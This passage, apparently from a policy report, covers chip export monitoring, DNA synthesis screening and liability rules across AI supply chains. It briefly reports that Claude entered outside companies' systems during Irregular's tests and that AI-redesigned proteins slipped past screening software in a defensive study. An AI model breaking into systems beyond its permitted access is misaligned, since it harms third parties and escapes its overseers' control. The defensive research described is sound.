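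Other governments can also affect how well the rule works. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures before the rule took effect. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia is preparing to warn its data centres about firms the US has blacklisted. The *New York Times* had reported that Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by YTL. This kind of arrangement is another example of the accountability horizon, because the owner of the building may know the operator but not the operator's customer.

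### Smuggled chips

Some chips never enter the legal rental market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

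Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is believable because it hurts Nvidia, but the company's claim of compliance deserves more caution because Congress is investigating it. Still, the admission and the claim could both be true. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and a chipmaker can check its own customer carefully without knowing where that customer's customer sends the machines.

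Cloud companies cannot monitor a smuggled chip, because none of them is billing anyone for its use. Nvidia has a record of a legal sale, and the new owner has strong reasons not to report the chip, so someone has to find the chip itself.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually closer still, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds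 delay. A cautious checker would use the 1,500 km limit, because radio links can carry a signal at nearly full light speed.

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for use in Johor, and the trusted server is nearby in Singapore. If the chip replies within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of the server, so it can't be in China. If a smuggler had taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, and the smuggler could only make it slower.

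A slow reply is ambiguous, however. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a congested network. The method therefore needs trusted servers near every approved location, and even then some honest customers will fail the test. The method also works only if the reply comes from the chip itself, which requires attestation. Without it, a smuggler might copy the secret key to a cheap computer that answers from Johor while the chip works in Shenzhen.

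A chip might also not respond at all. If it then shut itself down (failing closed), a broken internet connection could stop a hospital's computers. If it kept working (failing open), a smuggler could evade the check by disconnecting it from the internet. Sending an inspector after several missed responses seems better than either option. The inspector couldn't reach a chip already in China, but the missed responses would at least show which buyer to question.

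Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so smugglers would leave it off, though a data centre might install it to show that it has nothing to hide.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants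 the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. Still, his account is plausible because the physics is simple and Nvidia had already built similar software. Nobody has publicly answered the harder question of whether the checks would work reliably on every exported chip, against people trying to fool them.

The bill doesn't necessarily require signal checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule would give a data centre time to move things before the inspectors arrived. This is a good objection, and inspectors who came at random times would be much harder to fool.

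The committee's version also gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Read literally, this leaves out chips that smugglers have already delivered, unless someone moves them again. In mid-November, Congress was considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. If the bill passes then, the requirement might not take effect until late 2027.

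A location check would also have missed the arrangement in Johor, where the chips were reportedly in Malaysia and the customer was Chinese. The check can show that a chip is where it should be, but only the data centre's records can show who is using it. Neither shows what the user is training.

### Privacy and chips outside US control

All of this monitoring reveals sensitive information. The number of chips a company rents, and when, can reveal that it is about to train a new model. Google and Microsoft rent computing to AI developers while building models of their own, so a developer has good reason to keep the details of its workload from them. A cloud company should therefore send its reports to a government body with a duty of secrecy, not to other companies. Limiting the reports to very large customers also protects privacy, since most businesses will never rent 750 advanced chips.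 Location checks reveal less about the work, but foreign buyers may fear that if a chip reports to an American server, the United States could one day use that connection to switch it off.

That fear could push buyers towards chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, although these are generally less capable. The US can attach conditions to Nvidia's chips because Nvidia is an American company, but it can't impose location checks on Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. Stricter conditions on American chips might therefore reduce the share of the world's computing that American companies can monitor.

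A slowdown that included China would require China to monitor its own data centres and give the US some way to verify the results. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one country would not work, and surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that require both to cooperate. Without such cooperation, an American developer that delayed a training run would risk someone in China reaching the same capability on Chinese chips. That risk grows as the computing requirement falls, and neither the developer's cloud company nor Nvidia could warn the developer if this were happening.

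## DNA synthesis screening as a barrier to biological misuse of AI

Companies that make DNA to order may have the last chance to stop someone who has used a chatbot to plan a biological attack. That person would usually still need physical material, equipment and laboratory skill, and a DNA manufacturer can refuse to supply the material. AI developers buy computing from the cloud companies they would like to see monitor its use, but they usually have no dealings with DNA manufacturers.

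Screening DNA orders matters more as AI models improve. AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, according to *Open Letter* (2026), an appeal by scientists, security experts and technology executives published in June by the biotechnology news site GEN. The signatories call the evidence about today's threat "genuinely mixed", but they see a real possibility that lack of knowledge will hold attackers back much less in future, which would make getting the material a larger part of the difficulty.

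### How a company screens an order

A biologist who needs a gene sends its sequence, a string of letters, to a manufacturer, which makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with a benchtop synthesiser.

Manufacturers that screen orders start by using software to compare each order with a list of sequences of concern. The US *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) recommends checking for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, and widening the search, as knowledge improves, to all sequences known to contribute to disease or poisoning.

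A match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers have good reason to order parts of dangerous viruses. So the manufacturer also checks who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA. A trusted-access programme for biologists needs much the same evidence. If the answers leave doubt, a trained employee decides whether to ship the order, ask for more information or refuse.

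Nearly all DNA synthesis screening involves innocent customers. If a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to review those 1,000 orders and may never see a malicious one. A company could save money by making its software less strict, and its customers would have no reason to complain, just as they would have none about a lax identity check.

### Who screens and who doesn't

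Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2002, researchers showed that they could build a virus from synthetic DNA, and by the mid-2000s private organisations had written screening software for manufacturers, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009, manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop shared safeguards. Many of the largest manufacturers now screen their orders and keep records of them.

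Some DNA synthesis firms save money by not screening orders. The US government has acknowledged that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to secure the DNA supply chain, has set targets for 2030 that more than 80% of companies supplying synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second target refers to the companies that screen, an industry that barely met both would still have 28% of its companies either not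 screening or failing the test (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The share of orders not properly screened could be smaller, because the largest manufacturers are the most likely to screen.

### Testing the software on redesigned proteins

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers, but AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while it may still have the same function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested whether the software would recognise such proteins.

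The researchers used AI tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern and ran the corresponding sequences through existing screening software. Thousands of the altered versions got through, according to Microsoft. The team then worked with the software's providers to update it and ran a second trial. The updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the engineering news site GlobalSpec reported. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is a count and the second is a percentage of only the most dangerous sequences.

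Both trials took place on computers. GlobalSpec notes that the sequences were predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would behave in the real world. Some of the 3% might be harmless, and so might some of the sequences the software caught.

The 97% also describes the software's performance against the design tools the researchers used. Senior author Eric Horvitz concludes in *The Paraphrase Project*, his page about the work, that updated software can flag altered proteins of concern. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it is harder to predict which proteins somebody might create in future, by accident or on purpose. By November 2026, Monrad and colleagues were warning that AI agents had made many current screening methods potentially inadequate unless they are updated further. This warning deserves weight because it comes from an organisation that champions screening,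 and because Alexanian co-wrote the *Science* study and helped build an open-source screening tool.

AI developers therefore depend on a safeguard that their own products can weaken. A model that passes every test at release may still make the DNA manufacturers' software less reliable, and the manufacturers may not know this unless someone tells them. The Microsoft study is encouraging because the researchers found the fault, reported it to the people who could fix it and tested the fix. But the 97% figure doesn't show how many manufacturers have installed the update, or what their staff do when the software flags an order.

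### What AI developers count on

A June letter asks US legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the machines that make it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

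A developer can want screening without relying on it in its risk report. The report relies on screening if its conclusion would change without it. This reliance can be explicit, with screening named as one of the barriers to an attack, or implicit in an estimate of how likely someone with the model's help would be to succeed, because any such estimate assumes something about whether that person could get the DNA. The letter does not state how much weight OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives screening when judging its own models. But a company whose chief executive has asked Congress to make screening mandatory could hardly assume in its risk report that every manufacturer already screens orders.

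A developer that relies on screening needs to know how many manufacturers screen, in which countries, and how well. The 97% figure applies only to orders that reach a company running updated software, so using it alone in a risk estimate would be misleading. An industry-wide average would also mislead, because a malicious buyer would not pick a supplier at random.

The details a developer needs could also help an attacker. Another of Sentinel Bio's targets is "strategic ambiguity": policies and disclosures should leave a malicious buyer unsure which companies might let an order through. A public list of companies that don't screen would remove that uncertainty. A government body that tests manufacturers could instead give developers overall figures in confidence. Without such information, a developer should probably treat screening as extra protection and set its own safeguards as if a dangerous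 order might be filled.

### What the law requires in the United States

The US government first tied screening to research money in April 2024. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, describes a requirement that scientists with federal life sciences funding buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that follow the framework. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

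The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in stages and applies fully from October 2027. It allows funded researchers to buy only from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and run every order above a minimum length through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

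*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing *Science*'s coverage, reported that Stanford's Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the money runs out, suppliers could go on displaying certificates that nobody has checked recently.

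The policy's larger weakness is that it covers only buyers with federal funding. NTI points out that a supplier with both federal and private customers may choose to screen everyone but doesn't have to, and one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An AI developer worries most about a person acting alone, who probably has no federal grant. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all customers. That seems plausible for large suppliers, since one process for everyone may be simpler than two, but a developer can't count on it.

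Congress could close the gap. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for the industry. Senator Cotton's office lists several DNA companies among its supporters, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Companies that already screen have a commercial interest in making their competitors do the same, though that doesn't make them wrong. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill appears to have passed by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the combined version early in the next Congress.

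### The European proposal

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) would go further than the US policy because it would apply to sellers regardless of who their customers are. Sellers could supply listed products only to customers with a legitimate need, and would have to refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours.

| | US policy | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Not yet law |
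| Buyers covered | Those with federal life sciences funding | Everyone, including customers outside the EU |
| Benchtop machines | Must refuse jobs that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions offline | Must contain a screening mechanism |
| Records | At least eight years | Three years |
| Checks on suppliers | NIST tests suppliers and their software | National inspectors audit sellers and can make test purchases |
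| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years | Fines on sellers of up to 5% of worldwide turnover |

The US policy mainly threatens penalties for researchers who buy from the wrong supplier, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The EU would instead fine the seller, which decides whether to ship. Test purchases are also a good way to check whether a company's screening works in practice, including the part that depends on staff.

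The EU's proposed screening rules may not become law for some time. On 16 June 2026, health ministers agreed a position on an accompanying directive but only held a first debate on the regulation that contains the rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The regulation doesn't appear to have been adopted since.

DNA is also easy to ship across borders, so a developer with users worldwide needs more than American and European rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US requirements could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. This should work for suppliers that want American customers, but it gives those that sell only locally no reason to screen.

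### Should the duty fall on DNA companies or AI developers?

The best argument for requiring DNA companies to screen orders is that screening works whichever AI model gave the advice. An AI developer can refuse dangerous questions on its own service, but not when someone uses another company's model or runs an open-weight model at home. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper to the *Science* study, describes synthesis as the "key choke point" where digital designs become physical instructions. Screening can also stop an attacker who never used AI, and the records help investigators trace an order that got through.

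Screening DNA orders may also disrupt legitimate work less often than having AI developers refuse doubtful biology questions. Those refusals also affect students and researchers, most of whom will never order a dangerous sequence, while a DNA manufacturer has to question only the customers who order one.

The developer, however, can act earlier and may know more about intent. A user may tell a chatbot what they are trying to do, whereas a manufacturer sees a sequence and whatever explanation the customer gives. AI companies also profit from the models that add to the risk, so it would be unfair to leave the whole cost of the defence to DNA manufacturers. Screening also covers only synthetic DNA, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the US policy's focus on it leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more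 money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Anthropic's biological-misuse classifiers failed for 11 months, which is a good reason for DNA companies not to assume that AI developers have already stopped the dangerous users. AI developers can point out that many DNA buyers fall outside any screening requirement and that screening software needs constant updates. Monrad and colleagues concede that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then move their effort elsewhere.

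These arguments support placing a duty on both, and some policymakers are moving towards this. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats general-purpose AI models, specialised biological AI tools and DNA screening as separate parts of prevention. The EU proposal would create an advisory group of up to 25 experts to monitor AI models used in biology and advise on DNA products. If the group suspected that a model outside the EU's AI Act posed a serious biological risk, it could alert the Commission and member states and give them a contact at the model's developer.

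Neither the US policy nor the EU proposal sets up a channel between AI developers and DNA companies. If a developer bans a user for persistent questions about making a pathogen, and the same person orders DNA a month later, the manufacturer has no way of knowing about the ban. If the manufacturer refuses the order, its report goes to the authorities, and the developer may never find out that one of its users tried to buy the material. Sentinel Bio wants to build ways of passing such warnings to law enforcement, which could then connect the ban and the order without the companies sharing customer data with each other.

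## Who should answer when an outside part fails

If someone used a chatbot's advice and mail-order DNA to make a pathogen, the AI developer and the DNA manufacturer could each argue that the other should have stopped them. Companies could have the same argument over any outside system that AI safeguards depend on. A court or legislature settles it by deciding who has to pay for the harm and explain the failure to a regulator. That decision also affects how much each company spends on preventing the next failure.

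### Four rules

Under the simplest rule, the developer answers for the whole system, including the parts that others run. The developer chose the suppliers, decided the model was safe to test or release, and earns the revenue. An injured person also knows whom to sue, without first finding out that a firm called Irregular owned the test machine.

A company with enough buying power can also police suppliers several steps away. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, quotes Apple's statement that it had removed more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009. Even so, Brown notes that illegally mined Brazilian gold may have ended up in phones and game consoles. An AI developer has far less power over Apple than Apple has over a smelter, and Brown warns that companies dealing directly with customers may be unable to fix every risk they pass on.

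Alternatively, each company could answer for the part it controls. This seems fair, and it puts pressure on the engineers who can fix the fault. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that placing the whole burden on one company makes it liable for things it can neither know about nor control. They say a company using AI may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it either, or because it arises only when the parts work together.

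The control rule works poorly for risks that arise from a combination of parts. After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, each company could say that its part, the open connection or the model, was harmless on its own. Cen and colleagues cite interviews with engineers suggesting that people in a supply chain take responsibility only for the components they directly control, and may ignore harm elsewhere.

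Reed and colleagues therefore want the company that uses the AI to remain primarily responsible, and regulators to consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft helped fund their research, but the proposal hardly favors Microsoft, since it would bring more of the AI supply chain under regulation.

A third approach holds responsible whichever party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. It aims to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, regardless of blame. The answer looks easy for Irregular, where an engineer could have tested the connection in minutes. It is much harder to say whether Apple could verify a teenager's age more cheaply than a chatbot developer could estimate it. A court would have to rely on cost figures from the two companies, and each would have a reason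 to exaggerate its own.

Finally, all the responsible companies could be jointly liable. The injured person could then claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies would settle their shares among themselves. This is the best rule for someone who can't tell which part failed, because the companies have the logs and contracts needed to work that out. It also protects the injured person if one company goes bankrupt.

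The drawback is that a company with 5% of the fault may have to pay for all the harm if the others at fault have no money. Some suppliers would respond by charging more or leaving the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry that strict liability, which applies even without proof of fault, may lead companies to avoid using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

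### A $10 million harm

Suppose a fault in a supplier's safeguard has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm to outsiders, an expected loss of $100,000. The developer could build a second safeguard for $150,000, or the supplier could fix the fault for $20,000. Either measure would eliminate the risk, and each company does whatever costs it least.

If only the developer is liable and it cannot influence the supplier, nobody prevents the harm. Prevention would cost the developer $150,000, more than the expected loss of $100,000, and the supplier has no reason to spend anything. If only the supplier is liable, it spends $20,000 on prevention to avoid the $100,000 expected loss.

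The developer-only rule works much better if the developer can pay the supplier and verify the work. The developer would pay up to $100,000 for the fix, and the supplier would accept anything above $20,000. If they agree on $40,000 and the developer spends $5,000 on checking, the developer is $55,000 better off and the supplier makes a profit of $20,000. Without the check, a supplier that isn't liable would make more by taking the money without fixing the fault.

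| Who is liable | Who prevents the harm | Cost of prevention and checking | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with no influence over the supplier | Nobody | $0 | $100,000 |
| Supplier | Supplier | $20,000 | $0 |
| Developer, which pays the supplier and checks the work | Supplier | $25,000 | $0 |
| Supplier with only $1 million in assets | Nobody | $0 | $100,000 |
| Both, with the supplier bearing half | Supplier | $20,000 | $0 |
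| Both, with the supplier bearing 10% | Nobody | $0 | $100,000 |

Suppose a supplier with $1 million in assets could spend $20,000 to remove a 1% chance of causing $10 million in harm. It can't lose more than its assets, so its expected loss is $10,000, less than the cost of the fix. If the harm occurred, the injured people would go without the other $9 million. This matters for AI safeguards because some suppliers are start-ups, which may have few assets. A law could require them to carry insurance, and an insurer facing an expected claim of $100,000 would have good reason to insist on the fix. Joint liability would also help, because the developer would owe the $9 million the supplier couldn't pay and would therefore want to make sure the supplier had made the fix.

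Under joint liability, how the companies split the loss also matters. The supplier fixes the fault without payment from the developer only if it expects to bear more than 20% of the loss. If courts routinely assigned small suppliers a 10% share out of sympathy, those suppliers would leave the fault in place.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if companies can bargain freely, they will find the cheapest solution whoever is liable, and the liability rule will decide only who pays for it. A developer may be able to bargain this way with a testing firm it hires, but not with Apple or an unknown DNA manufacturer. Prevention therefore depends more on the liability rule when the tie between the companies is weaker.

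Bargaining also becomes harder when several developers share a supplier. Suppose four developers rely on the same testing firm, and a fault there costs each of them an expected $15,000. Fixing it would cost $20,000 and save them $60,000 in total, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each might wait for the others to pay. If the testing firm were liable for all four losses, it would fix the fault. This is a good argument for placing some liability directly on suppliers that serve much of the industry.

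The example assumes that both companies know about the fault and its probability, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection. The threat of a lawsuit can't make a company fix a fault that nobody has found, though it can make the company look harder for faults.

### What contracts can't change

Contracts between a developer and a supplier often include an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse the other for certain losses. They may also cap what the supplier owes. Suppose an outsider wins $10 million from the developer, and the supplier's indemnity is capped at one year's fees of $200,000. The developer still owes the outsider the full $10 million, but it recovers only $200,000 from the supplier and loses the other $9.8 million.

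The liability cap doesn't limit what an outsider can claim, because a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The companies whose systems Claude entered during Irregular's tests were not parties to Irregular's contract with Anthropic. If one of them sued Irregular, Irregular couldn't use a cap in that contract as a defense. Even if Anthropic had accepted all responsibility in the contract, the company could still sue Irregular, which would then ask Anthropic for the money.

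An outsider still needs a legal ground to sue, such as negligence, and the contract doesn't normally provide one. Outsiders also have to know that something happened and who was involved, and at least two victims of Irregular's tests didn't know until Anthropic told them. A confidentiality clause can't remove an outsider's right to sue, but it can make suing hard by hiding the supplier's name.

Users are in a weaker legal position than outsiders because they usually accept terms of service, which may limit their claims or require arbitration. So a teenager who signs up for a chatbot may have given up rights that a stranger hacked by the same model still has, though courts don't always enforce such terms, especially against minors.

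Money is also only one remedy. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. They argue that a company's power in the supply chain affects which of these remedies people can get. A family whose 15-year-old is using the adult version of a chatbot wants the account changed today, and damages two years later are a poor substitute. A developer and its supplier should therefore agree in advance who will shut off a faulty part, who will tell the people affected and who will pay.

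### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Regulators can also set safety standards in advance instead of waiting for lawsuits. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study who should have to meet such a standard. In the game, a model maker builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. An app company then adapts the model and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

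One of their examples, here with the revenue split equally, shows the effect with small numbers. The model maker adds safety *a* and the app company adds safety *b*, so the finished product has safety *a* + *b*. Each company receives ½(*a* + *b*) in revenue. The model maker pays *a*² for its contribution and the app company pays *b*², so each further improvement costs more than the one before. Without any rule, each company stops at 0.25, where a little more safety would cost as much as it earns, and the product's safety is 0.5.

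Suppose a regulator requires the app company's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already achieving. If the model maker contributes nothing, the app company has to supply all 0.49. That costs it 0.49² = 0.2401, while its revenue is 0.245. It still makes a tiny profit, so it complies. The model maker can foresee this, so it stops spending on safety.

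| Rule | Model maker adds | App company adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | App company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| App company's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety further. With a minimum of 0.38, the model maker would still gain by contributing nothing, and the product's safety would fall to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the model maker goes back to contributing 0.25, because the app company would add too little to replace its work. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce safety, since the product then has to be safer than it was without the rule.

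Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, some weak minimum backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also found that the right minimums for both companies can increase safety and both companies' profits, as in the table's last row. The companies couldn't reach that result with a promise alone, because once the model maker had contributed 0.5, the app company would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. A rule that binds both companies assures each that the other will do its part.

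These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number everyone can observe, that customers pay more for it, and that the regulator enforces the rule perfectly. Laufer stresses in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. He also argues that asking which single company is best placed to prevent harm is the wrong question, because a duty on one company changes what the others do. This is a serious objection to the cheapest-preventer rule, which treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed.

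The model fits outside safeguards only loosely. In it, the regulated company adapts the AI model and sells the result, whereas a DNA manufacturer does neither and earns nothing from a chatbot. But a developer could face a similar temptation. If the law required only DNA manufacturers to act, the developer might relax its own biology safeguards, expecting screening to catch whatever got through. Since failures in these cases are often invisible, it might never learn that it had relaxed them too much.

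*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about what happens without a rule. In its economic model, companies that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the model maker to invest more in safety. Audits and fines raise that investment further but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. The analysis assumes that competing companies are all alike. The result also depends on customers being able to recognise a safer model, but a developer often can't tell a good identity check from a lax one.

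A safety duty placed only on the company at the start of the chain doesn't guarantee a safe product, even if that company fully complies, because another company can later change the model. A 2025 paper by Aspen Hopkins, Sarah Cen and co-authors represents the supply chain as a network of models and datasets. In one of its case studies, a model maker builds a fairness requirement into its model, and a second company retrains the model for its own use. The second company can undo the requirement, though it gives up something else, such as accuracy.

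The same paper also shows that if each company can explain only its own part and relies on its suppliers' explanations for the rest, the error in the explanations can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. For example, if each step could double the error, four steps could multiply it by 16, and each step would add some error of its own. The proof concerns explanations of a model's decisions, not safety reports or liability, but it suggests that a law requiring each company to report to the next wouldn't necessarily give the last company an accurate picture.

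### Three European laws

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A recruitment firm that used a general chatbot to rank applicants could take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

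Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose tools, services or components go into it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This would give developers some of the visibility they lack, although it leaves the details to negotiation. Free open-source tools are generally exempt, so the maintainers of a library like LiteLLM wouldn't have to sign such an agreement.

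These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and most of the high-risk uses it lists now have a compliance date of 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and delay the Act's excessive demands without fixing them.

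The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Blycha and colleagues note that whether a product is defective depends partly on its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release.

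Under the directive, a component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The manufacturer is liable for a defective component that someone else supplies if the manufacturer authorised or consented to its inclusion. The component's maker can be liable too, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either, so the directive comes close to the joint liability rule. The companies can divide the compensation between them by contract, but they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person.

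An age signal might count as such a component, because a chatbot can use it to choose between its teen and adult versions. If a false signal gave a teenager the adult version and the teenager suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, the family might have a claim against the developer and perhaps the app store. They would still have to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The store could reply that its signal wasn't defective, because it matched the false birthdate the teenager had given.

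The directive compensates only people, not organisations, so the companies that AI models hacked during Irregular's tests couldn't claim under it. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, which excludes a shopper whose agent buys a scammer's gift card.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, takes a third approach. A bank remains fully responsible for the technology it buys from others, but financial supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. They can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs them can face daily penalties. A supplier can reject a recommendation, but national authorities can make banks stop using its service as a last resort. In November 2025, the supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

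Direct supervision helps when many companies share a supplier, because one inspection can serve all the customers and none of them has to pay for it alone. However, DORA is meant to protect the financial system, so an inspector might examine whether an AWS failure could disrupt banks, but probably not whether AWS would notice an extortion gang using Claude.

No court appears to have applied these laws to failures like those in the seven cases, so the table gives only their likely reach.

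| Outside part | AI Act, Article 25 | Product Liability Directive | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | No, for models still in testing | No, when the victims are organisations | No |
| Identity checks | Only within a high-risk system | Only if a failure injures a person or damages their property | Only for a supplier to financial firms |
| Cloud misuse monitoring | Only within a high-risk system | Unlikely, since most victims are organisations | Partly, through oversight of the largest cloud companies |
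| App store age signals | Rarely, since most chatbots aren't high-risk | Possibly, if a child suffers a recognised injury | No |
| Payment limits | Rarely | No, when the only loss is money | Partly, for the technology that banks and payment firms use |
| Compute monitoring | No | No | No, apart from cloud services to financial firms |
| DNA screening | No | Unlikely | No |

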